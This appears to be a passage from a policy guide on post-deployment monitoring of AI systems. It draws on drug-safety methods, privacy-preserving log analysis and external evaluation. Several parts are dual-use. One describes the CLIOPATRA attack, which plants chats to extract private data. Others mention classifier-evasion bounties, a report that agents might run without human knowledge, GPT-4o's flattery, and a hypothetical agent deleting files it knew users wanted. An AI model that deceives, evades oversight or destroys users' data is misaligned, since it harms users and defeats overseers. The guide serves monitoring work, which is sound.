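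Wrong answers are common enough that a small sample can measure how often they occur. If 8 per cent of answers are usually wrong, the standard error (the typical size of the chance variation) for a sample of 2,000 tasks is √(0.08 × 0.92 / 2,000), or about 0.6 percentage points. A reading of 10 per cent is more than three standard errors above the usual rate, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Checking all 7 million visible tasks would take 3,500 times as much work and tell the provider little more about the average. An increase of two percentage points would be serious, since at 10 million tasks a day it would mean 200,000 more wrong answers daily.

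However, small samples can hide a failure that affects only one kind of task. Suppose 1 per cent of tasks use an old programming language, and the share of wrong answers in that language doubles from 8 to 16 per cent. The daily sample contains about 20 such tasks, so the expected number of wrong answers in the whole sample rises from 160 to 161.6, which is too small a change to notice. To catch this, the provider can sample a fixed number of tasks from each language, then weight the results by how common each language is when calculating the overall error rate.

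### Reports, bounties and public sources

Several of the Code's methods rely on people outside the company telling it what went wrong. These include user feedback, anonymous channels, incident forms and regular conversations with the people the model affects. Their reports can reveal harm that never appears in a log, such as the loss of a week's work at a business. They can also describe kinds of failure that nobody at the company had thought of.

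Reports reveal some of the coding agent's risks much better than others. Developers will probably complain the same day if the agent deletes their files. But they can't report wrong answers they don't notice, and those are the ones most likely to end up in finished software. Attackers won't report their own misuse, and their victims rarely know which tool the attackers used.

The number of reports also depends on how easy it is to make one. If the provider adds a complaint button, reports of deletions may double even though the agent's behaviour hasn't changed. The provider should use reports to discover types of failure, then use the logs to measure how often each type occurs. A single reporting form would also help, because participants in NIST's workshops told Rao and colleagues that they did not know where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw.

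In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders for finding flaws. A successful entry proves that a flaw exists and usually shows how to reproduce it, but it doesn't show how often customers run into it. A bounty for getting past the cyberattack classifier would give the provider examples of what the classifier misses, which the analysts cannot find by reading flagged tasks. Receiving few entries is weak evidence of safety, because the reward may be too small to attract skilled people. The Code also mentions community tests and public leaderboards, which can show that a new version does worse on chosen tasks but not what customers use it for.

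Analysts can also search software repositories, known malware, forums and social media to learn how a model is used outside the provider's own service. They might find a discussion of how to get round the provider's filters, or malware that contains code from its agent. Proving where the code came from is difficult. The Code suggests watermarks, which are hidden patterns that identify a model's output, but Rao and colleagues cite research by Chan and others indicating that hostile users may easily remove them from text. Analysts also cannot search private repositories or closed forums. And if they wait for a story to attract attention, they will mostly find what journalists found first, a weakness that workshop participants saw in current incident monitoring.

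### Analysing logs without reading them

The logs of a coding agent contain customers' source code, sometimes their passwords and often personal data. No team could read 7 million of them a day, and most customers would object if one tried. The best-documented way round this is Clio, a system that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built to study its own users' conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, explain how it works:

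1. A language model reads each conversation and answers a set question about it, such as what task the user wanted done, leaving out private details.
2. The system turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and puts similar answers into clusters.
3. It discards clusters with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. A model writes a title and summary for each remaining cluster, again without private details.
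5. Another model checks the summaries and removes any cluster that still contains private information.

Analysts see only the clusters, sorted into a hierarchy from broad topics to narrow ones. To test accuracy, the team generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio reconstructed the distribution of topics with 94 per cent accuracy, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. In an analysis of 5,000 real conversations, the team found no private information in the final clusters. A run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. At that price, analysing the coding agent's 7 million visible tasks would cost about $3,400 a day, or roughly $1.2 million a year. The actual cost would probably be higher, because a coding task produces a longer log than a chat.

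The accuracy figure measures how well Clio sorts artificial chats into broad subjects, not how many harmful conversations it would find. Anthropic's use of Clio to discover a network of automated accounts is better evidence of its value for monitoring. The accounts, which Anthropic banned, were using the free version of Claude to produce spam for search engines. Tamkin and colleagues describe this kind of coordinated misuse as invisible in any single conversation.

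Clio's third step, discarding small clusters, protects individuals but seriously limits monitoring, because it also discards the requests of a lone attacker if they resemble nobody else's. For the coding agent, a system like Clio could reveal a type of misuse that the plan does not yet cover, but it could not count unauthorised deletions, because staff have to confirm those case by case. The provider therefore needs a second procedure for reviewing individual logs, with strict rules on who may open one and why.

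Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and let outsiders use it. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The teams wrote the questions and received only the resulting categories. METR's team looked at Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to estimate how much time it saves.

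The pilot showed that a badly worded question can easily mislead, and the mistake is hard to spot because nobody can read the underlying conversations. The outside teams tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's own traffic. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that a model asked to name a problem in every conversation will name one, however small, so the results overstate how often things go wrong. If the coding agent's provider asked a model what the agent had done wrong in each task, the results could show alarming numbers of failures even on an ordinary day. The provider can avoid this by allowing "nothing notable" as an answer.

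Some evidence suggests that working from clusters doesn't distort the broad picture. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025) compared an analysis of Clio's clusters with a direct analysis of conversations and found similar results, for instance on how much different occupations use AI. The comparison is reassuring about large categories, but it didn't test whether clustering preserves rare events.

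Clio's privacy protections are not mathematically proven. Tamkin and colleagues explain that formal guarantees are difficult to apply to summaries in ordinary language, so they relied on several imperfect layers and tested the result. *Urania* (2025) presents its alternative as the first method to summarise conversations with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change what the system publishes. The method builds its summaries from keywords that several conversations share. This limit makes the method less useful for safety monitoring, because a danger that appears in only one conversation can barely affect the output.

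*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack on a copy of Clio that the researchers ran on their own computers. They planted chats written to make the summaries disclose details from someone else's conversation. The targets were artificial medical chats, and the attacker already knew the person's age, sex and one symptom. The attack recovered the illness in up to 65 per cent of cases, and when it gave an answer, it was almost always right. The model that checks summaries for private information failed to catch major leaks.

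Anthropic acknowledged the risk and described extra filtering it was considering. But it regards such an attack as impractical on the real system, because an attacker would not know when the company was sampling conversations and would have to get enough planted chats into a random sample of enormous traffic. A team at Imperial College London also spent two weeks trying to identify users in the pilot's data and failed. Annamalai and colleagues reply that this audit did not consider an attacker with inside knowledge of a study, such as a researcher or a researcher's acquaintance.

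Both sides have a point, and the disagreement matters most when a provider publishes its clusters. If a provider uses such a system only for internal monitoring, outside attackers have no summaries to read. A provider that wants to share results with regulators or researchers should first raise the minimum cluster size, as Anthropic plans to do, although the results will then reveal even less about rare behaviour.

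### Hidden reasoning and outside evaluators

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Providers often hide this text, called the chain of thought, from users, so they may be the only ones able to monitor it. It can help explain why the coding agent deleted a folder. The command log records the deletion, while the chain of thought may show that the agent mistook the folder for temporary files, or that it knew the user wanted the files and removed them anyway. The provider should write clearer instructions if the agent made a mistake, and investigate the model if it knew.

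Chains of thought are limited evidence because a model's written reasoning may not match what produced its answer, and it may become harder to read, as a later section explains. Rao and colleagues quote researchers who call the early results promising but say more work is needed on how to build such monitoring. Under the plan, the provider should use chains of thought to investigate cases, but not to dismiss an alert from the command log because the reasoning looks harmless.

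Measure 3.5 also requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, its chains of thought, and the version with the fewest safety measures. The last of these matters for assessing cyberattack risk because, if the public version refuses to help, an evaluator can't tell whether the model is able to write an attack. A user who gets past the refusals can use whatever ability the model has. Signatories don't have to give evaluators this access for a given risk if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one they have already assessed.

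The Code also protects the evaluators. A signatory must publish its criteria for choosing them and may not train on their tests without permission. It may not retaliate over their findings if they follow certain rules, such as not deliberately disrupting the service. It can normally delay publication of the findings by no more than 30 business days.

How much the evaluators can find depends on how deeply they can look into the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels of access:

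| Access | What the evaluator can do | Main limit or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send requests and read the answers, sometimes with chains of thought | May miss abilities that the answers do not show |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal values, such as the probability of each possible next word | Can reveal details of the model's design |
| White-box | Also examine all internal activity and retrain the model | Greatest danger of leaks and theft |

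A signatory can supply all three things that Measure 3.5 names through black-box access alone. The paper argues that evaluators would overlook fewer dangerous abilities if they had deeper access. It concedes that this would take staff time and expose trade secrets, and suggests safeguards that other industries use, such as temporary accounts and confidentiality agreements. The Code doesn't specify how many evaluators are "adequate", so a signatory should put a number in its plan.

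Some evaluators already get more access than Measure 3.5 requires. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public information such as how the companies used them. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on a small scale without human knowledge. An evaluator who could only query public products could hardly have reached that conclusion. But even deep access to a model mainly shows what it can do, so the provider still needs usage data to learn how often the model does those things for customers.

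### Use that the provider cannot see

The provider has no content to examine for three million of the coding agent's daily tasks. Anthropic's published studies have a similar gap. The pilot excluded business customers and everyone who uses Claude through the API, and its Claude Code sample included only consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models.

The hidden tasks may differ from the visible ones. Customers who forbid logging may be banks or hospitals, where the agent works on more valuable files. If the rate of unauthorised deletions is the same among these customers, there are about 4 hidden cases a day alongside the 10 visible ones. If the rate is five times as high, there are about 21 hidden cases, and the provider sees less than a third of the total. The provider should therefore state the share of tasks it can see, 70 per cent here, beside every rate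 it reports.

The provider can still get some information without seeing the contents. A customer may let it collect counts, such as how many deletions the agent made and how many the user reversed. The provider can also supply a program that checks the logs on the customer's own computers and returns only totals. Even data without contents need care, because exact times and details of an agent's activity can help an outsider identify its user, as Rao and colleagues note. If a customer refuses all of this, the provider can at least use the contract to require the customer to report serious failures.

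Products that other companies build on the model leave a further gap in the data. Rao and colleagues report that developers often depend on those companies to tell them how people use a model. They also describe the same problem inside organisations, where staff use AI tools through personal accounts without the employer's knowledge. For high-risk systems, the written agreement between the model provider and the company building the system can require that company to share certain counts and incidents. For other products, the model provider has to negotiate access to this information itself.

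The gap is widest for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. When others run the model themselves, the provider has no logs. It knows how many people downloaded the model from its own page but not how much they use it, so it has no usable denominator for incident rates. The provider can still draw on public sources, reports, and research by outsiders, who can test the model without asking permission.

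The provider of an open-weight model also loses most of its ways to respond to a problem. A provider can restore an older version of the coding agent for every customer within hours, but it can't recall downloaded weights from thousands of private computers. It can still publish a warning and a corrected version, and delay the next release. A plan for an open-weight model must therefore rely more on the decision to release and on the tests before it. The provider could also offer the model through its own API for a few months first and monitor it there, although hostile users may wait until they can run it unobserved.

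### Checking the plan for gaps

The six kinds of monitoring in NIST's report can serve as a checklist. The three entries for the coding agent cover whether the system works as intended and part of security, but going through the other categories soon turns up gaps:

- **Infrastructure:** a server failure may stop the agent halfway through a task and leave a customer's files in a broken state.
- **Human factors:** users may approve deletions without reading them. The provider could count approvals given within a second of the request.
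- **Security:** the plan covers people who misuse the agent, but not outsiders who hide instructions for it in a web page or a file.
- **Compliance:** the provider should check that it really keeps no contents from customers who forbid it.
- **Effects on society:** if thousands of companies use the agent, the same security flaw may spread through all their software.

The entry on human factors affects the plan because the first response to a rise in deletions is to ask for the user's approval every time, which will do little if users click without reading. Rao and colleagues found that human factors made up a larger share of workshop participants' comments than of the research papers' content, so a provider that bases its plan on the literature could easily overlook them.

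The checklist only helps an auditor find missing subjects. A provider could make its plan look complete by writing one weak indicator under each heading, so the auditor still has to examine the seven items in every entry.

### Common faults and how they show

Counts without denominators are easy to recognise, because the report gives totals that nobody can compare. If reports of deleted files rise from 40 to 80 a month while the number of tasks triples, the total looks alarming although the rate has fallen by a third. Missing a rise in the rate is more dangerous. If customers leave and the number of tasks halves, a steady 40 reports a month means the rate has doubled.

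An auditor can tell from the alarm log when a threshold has no action attached. For example, the same alarm might have gone off 14 times in a quarter, and someone marked each one as seen, but nothing changed in the product. Sometimes the provider then raises the threshold to stop the alarms. That may be reasonable if they were false, but the plan should require a written reason and approval from someone outside the product team.

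A provider that monitors only its own product gets data only from its own website and app, although much of the model's use may be elsewhere. Measure 3.5 does not limit monitoring to the provider's own systems. The auditor can compare the tasks the plan covers with the total traffic through the API, and ask how the company learned of its last ten serious problems. If it learned of most of them from newspapers or other companies' angry customers, the provider is monitoring the wrong places.

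Even a good monitoring plan can be impossible to audit if records are missing. The Code's chapter on safety and security warns that information about the events before an incident may be lost or overwritten by the time a company learns of it. If the coding agent's provider deletes its command logs after seven days and a customer notices after ten days that files are missing, nobody can establish whether the agent removed them. The provider should therefore base the storage period on how long each kind of harm usually takes to be discovered, within the limits of privacy law and its contracts.

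## Finding signals with the methods of drug safety

The alarm thresholds in a monitoring plan only catch failures that somebody anticipated. To find the others, a provider has to search its complaints and logs for unexpected patterns. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither Article 72 nor Measure 3.5 prescribes a method for this. Drug regulators have searched this way since the 1960s, and many proposals for AI borrow from their field, pharmacovigilance. It covers the detection, assessment and prevention of harms from medicines after approval.

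### Why trials miss harms

A company usually tests a new drug on a few thousand people before approval. If the drug causes liver failure in 1 patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 patients has a 74 per cent chance of containing no cases. Trials also tend to leave out very old people, pregnant women and patients with several illnesses. Many last only months, but patients may take the drug for decades.

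Drug safety rules developed in response to disasters. In 1937 an untested liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 Americans, and a year later Congress required manufacturers to provide evidence of safety before sale. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence et al., 2025) traces the duty to report adverse reactions to a 1962 law, passed after the sedative thalidomide caused severe limb defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States. Britain opened its Yellow Card scheme for doctors' reports in 1964, and the World Health Organization began pooling reports from several countries in 1968.

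### From a report to a withdrawal

The process starts when a doctor, pharmacist or patient suspects that a drug has done harm and sends in a form. Regulators call this a spontaneous report because nobody asked for it. In the United States, manufacturers must pass on the reports they receive, but reporting is voluntary for doctors and patients. The country long kept separate databases for drugs (FAERS) and vaccines (VAERS). On 11 March 2026 the FDA moved its drug reports into a new platform, the Adverse Event Monitoring System, which also replaces VAERS, according to CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS*.

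Next, analysts look for signals. They read striking cases one by one, and a program compares how often each harm appears with each drug.

To judge whether a drug caused the harm in a single case, the analysts ask standard questions about whether the harm began after the patient took the drug, stopped when the patient stopped taking it, and came back when the patient started again. They also ask whether another illness or medicine could explain it. One common questionnaire, the Naranjo scale of 1981, has ten such questions, and a score of nine or more counts as a "definite" link. Few cases score that high, because a doctor can rarely justify giving a patient the suspected drug again.

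Software has an advantage here because providers can try to reproduce a failure without harming anyone. If the coding agent from the previous section has deleted a customer's folder, the provider can repeat the task a hundred times on a copy of the files, then another hundred times with the previous version of the model.

Reports alone cannot show how common a harm is, so regulators also carry out active surveillance. Researchers take the health records of a defined population, identify everyone who received the drug, and compare their illnesses with those of similar people who did not. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, an American network of health organisations, checks its records repeatedly as new data arrive. Repeated checks raise the risk of a false alarm by chance, so the network uses sequential tests, which require stronger evidence to compensate. Gailmard and colleagues cite research showing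 that this approach makes detection faster and more powerful.

If the evidence holds up, the regulator can add a side effect to the label, write to doctors, require a prominent warning, restrict who may receive the drug, order a new study, or have the drug withdrawn. The rough equivalents for an AI provider are notifying customers, issuing new instructions, removing a tool such as file deletion, and returning to an older version.

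The sequence can be quick, as it was with RotaShield, a vaccine against a stomach virus that American regulators licensed in August 1998. By July 1999 the vaccine database held 15 reports of a dangerous bowel obstruction in infants. Health authorities recommended pausing its use, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October. The obstruction is rare in infants and the cases appeared soon after vaccination, so even 15 reports stood out.

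### Rofecoxib

Rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, caused much more harm and was withdrawn only after five years. Merck developed it to avoid the bleeding ulcers that older painkillers such as naproxen can cause. When the FDA approved it on 20 May 1999, about 5,000 patients had taken it in trials, which showed no increase in heart attacks.

In November 2000, researchers published the VIGOR trial, in which 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis took either rofecoxib or naproxen. Rofecoxib roughly halved the rate of serious stomach problems, but 20 patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 4 on naproxen. The article counted only 17 of the 20. When the journal's editors objected in 2005, the authors replied that the other three heart attacks had happened after the cut-off date for the analysis.

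Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart and that rofecoxib did not harm it. The VIGOR trial could not show whether this was true because it had no placebo group. The FDA's advisers discussed the results in February 2001. Rofecoxib stayed on sale after April 2002 with a new label that described the results and advised caution in patients with heart disease.

Active surveillance provided further evidence. David Graham of the FDA and his colleagues studied the records of 1.4 million members of Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health organisation. They found that patients on rofecoxib had 59 per cent higher odds of serious coronary heart disease than patients on celecoxib, a similar painkiller. At high doses, the odds were about 3.6 times as high. Graham presented the findings in August 2004.

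A month later, Merck stopped another trial, in which 2,586 people with a history of bowel polyps took rofecoxib or a placebo. Heart attacks, strokes and other clots affected 46 people on rofecoxib and 26 on the placebo, or 1.50 and 0.78 cases per 100 patients a year. Merck withdrew the drug worldwide on 30 September 2004, after about 80 million people had taken it. Graham's team estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. In 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the American lawsuits.

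Spontaneous reports contributed little because the increase was too small for a doctor to notice in a single practice. At the trial's rates, a doctor with 50 such patients would expect 0.39 cases a year without the drug and 0.75 with it. And when a man of 65 with arthritis has a heart attack, his doctor has no particular reason to suspect his painkiller. Reports work for a harm that is otherwise rare and follows quickly, like the bowel obstruction in infants, but work badly for an increase in something that already happens often. Among the coding agent's failures, the rise in wrong answers is of the second kind, so the plan relies on daily samples to detect it.

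The delay was also partly a failure to act. Jüni and colleagues pooled the trials in 2004 and concluded that the risk of heart attacks had been visible by the end of 2000. For almost four years, the company and the regulator had a signal and an innocent explanation for it, and no rule required either of them to find out quickly whether the explanation was right.

### A disproportionality calculation

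Report databases don't show how many people took a drug without coming to harm. Disproportionality analysis works around this by checking whether a harm makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one product, compared with reports about other products.

Suppose a public database holds 1,000 reports about model A and 10,000 about all other models. Of these, 30 reports about model A and 60 about the other models describe unauthorised file deletion.

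| | Unauthorised deletion | Other complaints | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | a = 30 | b = 970 | 1,000 |
| Other models | c = 60 | d = 9,940 | 10,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides one share by the other:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)] = 0.03 ÷ 0.006 = 5

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares deletions with other complaints instead of with all reports:

ROR = (a × d) / (b × c) = (30 × 9,940) / (970 × 60) ≈ 5.1

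When the harm is a small part of all reports, the two ratios are almost the same. Both can be high by chance, so analysts calculate a 95 per cent confidence interval. They take the natural logarithm of the ROR, add and subtract 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d), and convert both results back to ratios. The interval here runs from 3.3 to 8.0.

A widely used rule, which Evans, Waller and Davis published in 2001, counts a PRR as a signal if it is at least 2, rests on at least three reports, and has a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the table departs from what chance would produce. It is about 62 here, and model A easily passes all three tests. For the ROR, analysts usually require a minimum number of reports and an interval whose lower end exceeds 1.

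Such rules produce false alarms when analysts screen many combinations. A database with 20 models and 200 kinds of failure has 4,000 pairs to test. If 2.5 per cent of them crossed the threshold by chance, analysts would have 100 false signals to investigate. Small counts cause most of these false signals, so many agencies use methods that pull ratios towards 1 when there are few reports. One version adds 0.5 to both the observed and the expected number of reports. With 3 reports where 0.3 are expected by chance, the ratio falls from 10 to 4.4. For Model A's 30 deletions, where 8.2 are expected, it falls only from 3.7 to 3.5.

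### How publicity and silence distort the ratio

The ratio measures what people report, which can change while the model stays the same. Suppose a newspaper reports that model A deleted a company's database. Users who hadn't reported their own lost files now send in 60 more reports, although the model deletes no more files than before. Model A now has 90 deletion reports out of 1,060, and its PRR rises from 5 to about 14.

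Publicity can also hide a signal. If model A becomes notorious for flattering its users and attracts 4,000 complaints about flattery, its 30 deletion reports are now 30 out of 5,000, or 0.6 per cent. This is the same share as for the other models, so the PRR is 1. Analysts can uncover the signal by excluding the flattery complaints and recalculating, but only if they realise what has happened.

Under-reporting is a bigger problem than publicity. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in 2006 and found that a median of 94 per cent of adverse drug reactions went unreported. The middle half of the estimates ran from 82 to 98 per cent. In studies of particular serious reactions, the median was still about 85 per cent.

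If people everywhere report 6 per cent of all problems, the PRR stays at 5 because every cell of the table shrinks by the same proportion. Underreporting then mainly makes rare harms harder to detect. Twenty real cases would produce 1.2 reports on average, with only about a 12 per cent chance of reaching the minimum of three.

Uneven reporting can reverse the result. Suppose model A's users are professional programmers who report 18 per cent of deletions, while users of other models report 2 per cent, the two ends of Hazell and Shakir's middle range. The 30 reports then represent about 167 deletions, and the 60 reports represent 3,000. If all users report 6 per cent of other problems, the true ratio is about 0.6, so deletions make up a smaller share of model A's problems than of its competitors', despite a PRR of 5.

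Even a correct PRR does not show which model is riskier to use. Suppose model A handled 600 million tasks in the period, the other models combined handled the same number, and people reported every deletion. Model A would have deleted files in 30 tasks and the others in 60, so its rate would be half theirs. Its PRR is high only because people reported few other problems with it.

Self-driving cars are a rare case in which public reports of AI failures can be checked against a fuller record. Companies that test these cars in California must report every collision within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these collisions month by month with the press-based AI Incident Database and found a correlation of only 0.12. The paper also used each source to sort the months into six phases, ranging from no known incidents to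 well-controlled ones. The two sources gave the same phase in 15 per cent of months, compared with the 10 per cent expected by chance. The paper counts 85 months of overlap, although its dates cover only 74. Some mismatch is to be expected, because the state counts minor collisions in California while the database collects newsworthy events from anywhere. Even so, the press reports gave almost no indication of whether the cars were colliding more often.

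Mengesha and colleagues used estimates of chatbot use to study how often chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when American users sought support. The AI Incident Database had 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. From OpenAI's statistics and web traffic figures, the team estimated that harmful conversations had risen from 2.4 million to 4 million. Total conversations on the subject had tripled from 4 million to 12 million, so the harmful share had fallen from 60 to 33 per cent. This result depends heavily on OpenAI, because the fall comes from the company's own tests on conversations it described as challenging. The team applied those test results to every chatbot. Their model puts the probability that harm per conversation is falling while use grows at only 59 per cent.

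### What the AI proposals would build

Gailmard and colleagues want a reporting system that the government runs, alone or with partners. They reviewed 21 studies of American reporting systems and compared the designs of 11 systems, including the drug database and the confidential scheme in which pilots report near misses to NASA. Under their plan, developers would have to report a short list of serious events, such as safety-critical failures and security breaches, while users could report lesser harms voluntarily. Developers who reported promptly would have some protection from punishment unless they had been wilfully negligent. Existing agencies would handle reports in their own fields, so a report of a medical device failure would go to the FDA.

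*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by Governor Gavin Newsom, also recommends compulsory reports from developers, voluntary reports from users, and a narrow list of reportable events that the authorities can later extend. It suggests that a developer might be exempted from some reporting duties if it tests its model thoroughly before release and publishes a summary. This fits badly with the lessons of drug safety, where rofecoxib's early trials had also looked reassuring and reporting exists to catch what such tests miss.

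Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a policy brief by three of the researchers behind the Gailmard paper, argues that this kind of system need not involve massive new spending or new agencies. But Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that administering and reviewing mandatory reports of cyber incidents will cost the American cybersecurity agency billions of dollars over ten years. They expect the benefits to be far greater. A short list of reportable events would keep the cost down. Both papers also favour a short list because large numbers of trivial reports have obscured serious ones in other fields.

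*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes a dispute between those who would require reports only of serious incidents and those who would include every incident and near miss. The second group argues that some harms look insignificant individually but become severe when they add up. The way a PRR is calculated partly supports this group's position, because it compares one kind of complaint with all the others, and a database of only serious incidents would have little to compare them with. If the law requires reports only of serious incidents, the database therefore also needs many voluntary reports of other incidents, even if officials never read most of them individually.

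Incident reports still lack a denominator, a measure of how much each system is used, as Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge. In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) propose that governments collect it. Companies would tell the authorities how many people use a model, how much work it does in each sector and region, what people use it for and how often it uses tools such as a web browser. Officials could then link these figures to incidents. The paper cites the precedent of Britain's Office for National Statistics, which receives aggregated data from payment companies and has legal power to demand data from businesses. The main obstacle is that a breakdown by sector would show competitors where the gaps in the market are.

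In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) describe a mechanism they first proposed in 2025. Anyone who deals with a particular system can report a bad experience, and a program looks for patterns across the reports. The organisation in charge, which could be the provider, a customer or an outsider, decides beforehand which patterns will lead to action. In one of their examples, a hospital collected doctors' comments on an AI tool that writes up consultations and found that it tended to make mistakes with medicines that patients must take on a schedule.

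The paper contrasts two American databases to show why patterns across reports matter more than any single complaint. The consumer finance regulator forwards each complaint to the bank concerned, which must reply. Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation resulting from the collected complaints, although academics have found worrying trends in them. The vaccine database exists to reveal problems that are reported unusually often. After doctors noticed cases of heart inflammation following COVID-19 vaccination, analysis of its reports helped to show that the extra risk was concentrated in younger men. The researchers think that breaking the reports down by age and sex from the start would have shown this sooner.

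Dai and colleagues' example from AI is the update that OpenAI made in April 2025 to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users complained online that the model flattered them, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication, and OpenAI reversed the update about a week later. Social media served as a reporting system because the fault affected almost everyone and screenshots of it were entertaining to share. Around the same time, accounts appeared, mostly on Reddit, of users who had developed spiritual delusions over weeks of conversation, but these led to no comparable response. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that this problem was also harder to fix.

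Two proposals borrow other parts of drug regulation. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), a predecessor of Stein and Dunlop's report on monitoring, recommends continued scrutiny after release as well as approval gates, where developers must convince a regulator that a powerful model is safe before going further. Balendran and colleagues (2024), in *npj Digital Medicine*, apply the methods of pharmacovigilance to algorithms in health care, which they call "algorithmovigilance". Health care is the field closest to drug safety because it already has patient records, clinicians who report problems and regulators used to receiving such reports.

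The newest proposals, from 2026, focus on analysis. Mengesha and colleagues would require every analyst to start with a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm and over what period. Abraham and colleagues found that their statistical model could not reliably place a kind of incident in one of their six phases. They would leave the final decision to a panel of experts, much as public health officials declare the stage of an epidemic. Mehta's *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) draws on bank regulation instead. Bank supervisors learned from the 2008 crisis that institutions can each look sound while all building up the same risk. Mehta's system covers models that laboratories use internally, so it cannot replace monitoring of released products, but those products can also share a risk if hundreds of them depend on one model. Drug regulators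 faced a milder form of this problem after rofecoxib, when they had to reconsider every painkiller in its class.

### Where a model differs from a drug

A tablet of rofecoxib contained the same substance in 2004 as in 1999, so reports from those five years could be added together, but an AI provider may change its model several times a year. The usual suggestion is to record the version in every report, as European rules require the brand and batch number for biological medicines. Regulators already monitor flu vaccines, which also change regularly. Separating reports by version, however, leaves fewer for each one. If model A's 1,000 reports cover ten versions equally, each version has three deletion reports, the minimum for a signal, and the confidence interval around a PRR of 5 runs from about 1.6 to 16. Analysts can pool versions if tests show that they behave alike.

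Dose is also harder to define for AI than for drugs. Prescription records show roughly how much of a drug patients took and for how long. An AI task may take a second or three days, so the number of tasks is a poor measure of exposure. For self-driving cars, distance driven is a natural measure, and Abraham and colleagues used it to argue that the number of incidents was due to growing use rather than greater danger. Their evidence for this is weak, because the fall they found in incidents per mile could easily be due to chance. For a coding agent, a provider could count commands run or files changed, depending on the harm it is studying.

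Regulators approve a drug for particular illnesses, and although doctors also prescribe it for others, analysts have a fair idea of who takes it. They also know how often people of a given age have heart attacks without the drug. A general-purpose model has no typical user, and few people have measured how often human programmers make mistakes such as deleting the wrong folder. Analysts can still compare similar tasks on two models, or on two versions of one model, without knowing the human rate. This shows whether an update made things worse, but not whether customers would have been safer without the agent, which a regulator needs to know when considering a withdrawal.

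The comparison with drug safety is weakest for deliberate misuse. Unlike patients taking a drug, some people study models in order to commit fraud or write malware, and they change their methods when a provider blocks them. Mengesha and colleagues assume that risk grows with recorded use, and admit that their method struggles with intentional harm. They could not classify two of their three examples, cyberattacks and deepfake scams, and could classify the third, fraud with cloned voices, only with a weak measure of exposure. Someone may also flood a database with false complaints about a competitor. Dai and colleagues treat this as a problem that better design can address, for instance by checking a sample of reports. That may keep out false complaints, but it does not help detect people who misuse models. For misuse, a provider will learn more from its security staff and its logs than from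 any method in this section.

A patient remembers taking a tablet, but a rejected job applicant may never learn that a model ranked the applications. Dai and colleagues would therefore accept reports from people other than users, such as relatives and patients, though this helps only those who already suspect that the system caused harm.

In other respects, AI providers are better placed than drug companies. A doctor's report may be a few lines written from memory weeks after the event. The coding agent's log records the exact command, the time, the version and the user's instructions, including for the millions of tasks in which nothing went wrong. The provider can therefore calculate the actual rate of problems in the tasks it is allowed to see, whereas a drug regulator has to rely on a PRR. The provider can also run the equivalent of a small clinical trial by giving a new version to a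 random 1 per cent of customers and comparing them with the rest.

But logs usually don't record the harm that follows from a system's output. The triage tool's provider, for example, cannot see what happened to the patients. The rofecoxib study at Kaiser Permanente was possible because one organisation held records of both prescriptions and heart attacks. A similar study of the triage tool would need to link its ratings to the hospitals' records of later admissions. For a chatbot that gives health advice to the public, nobody holds a record of what happened to the users afterwards.

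Another difference is that an AI model's logs belong to the company whose product is under suspicion, or to its customers. By contrast, Graham could study rofecoxib in health records that Merck did not control, and outside researchers can search the public drug database. Gailmard and colleagues describe RADAR, a partnership of academics and regulators that found some side effects sooner than the FDA did alone. If Merck had held the only record of its patients' heart attacks, its theory about naproxen would have been much harder to refute. A provider that relies on its logs to show that a signal is false should therefore let an outsider repeat the analysis.

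## Following up a serious incident

To continue the invented example, on Monday 1 March 2027 the coding agent deletes a folder on a hospital's server while clearing out old scripts. The folder contained the dosing tables that the pharmacy's software uses. On Tuesday a nurse works out a dose by hand and gets it wrong, and a patient ends up in intensive care. On Thursday a hospital technician complains to the provider about missing files. He doesn't mention the patient because he hasn't heard about her.

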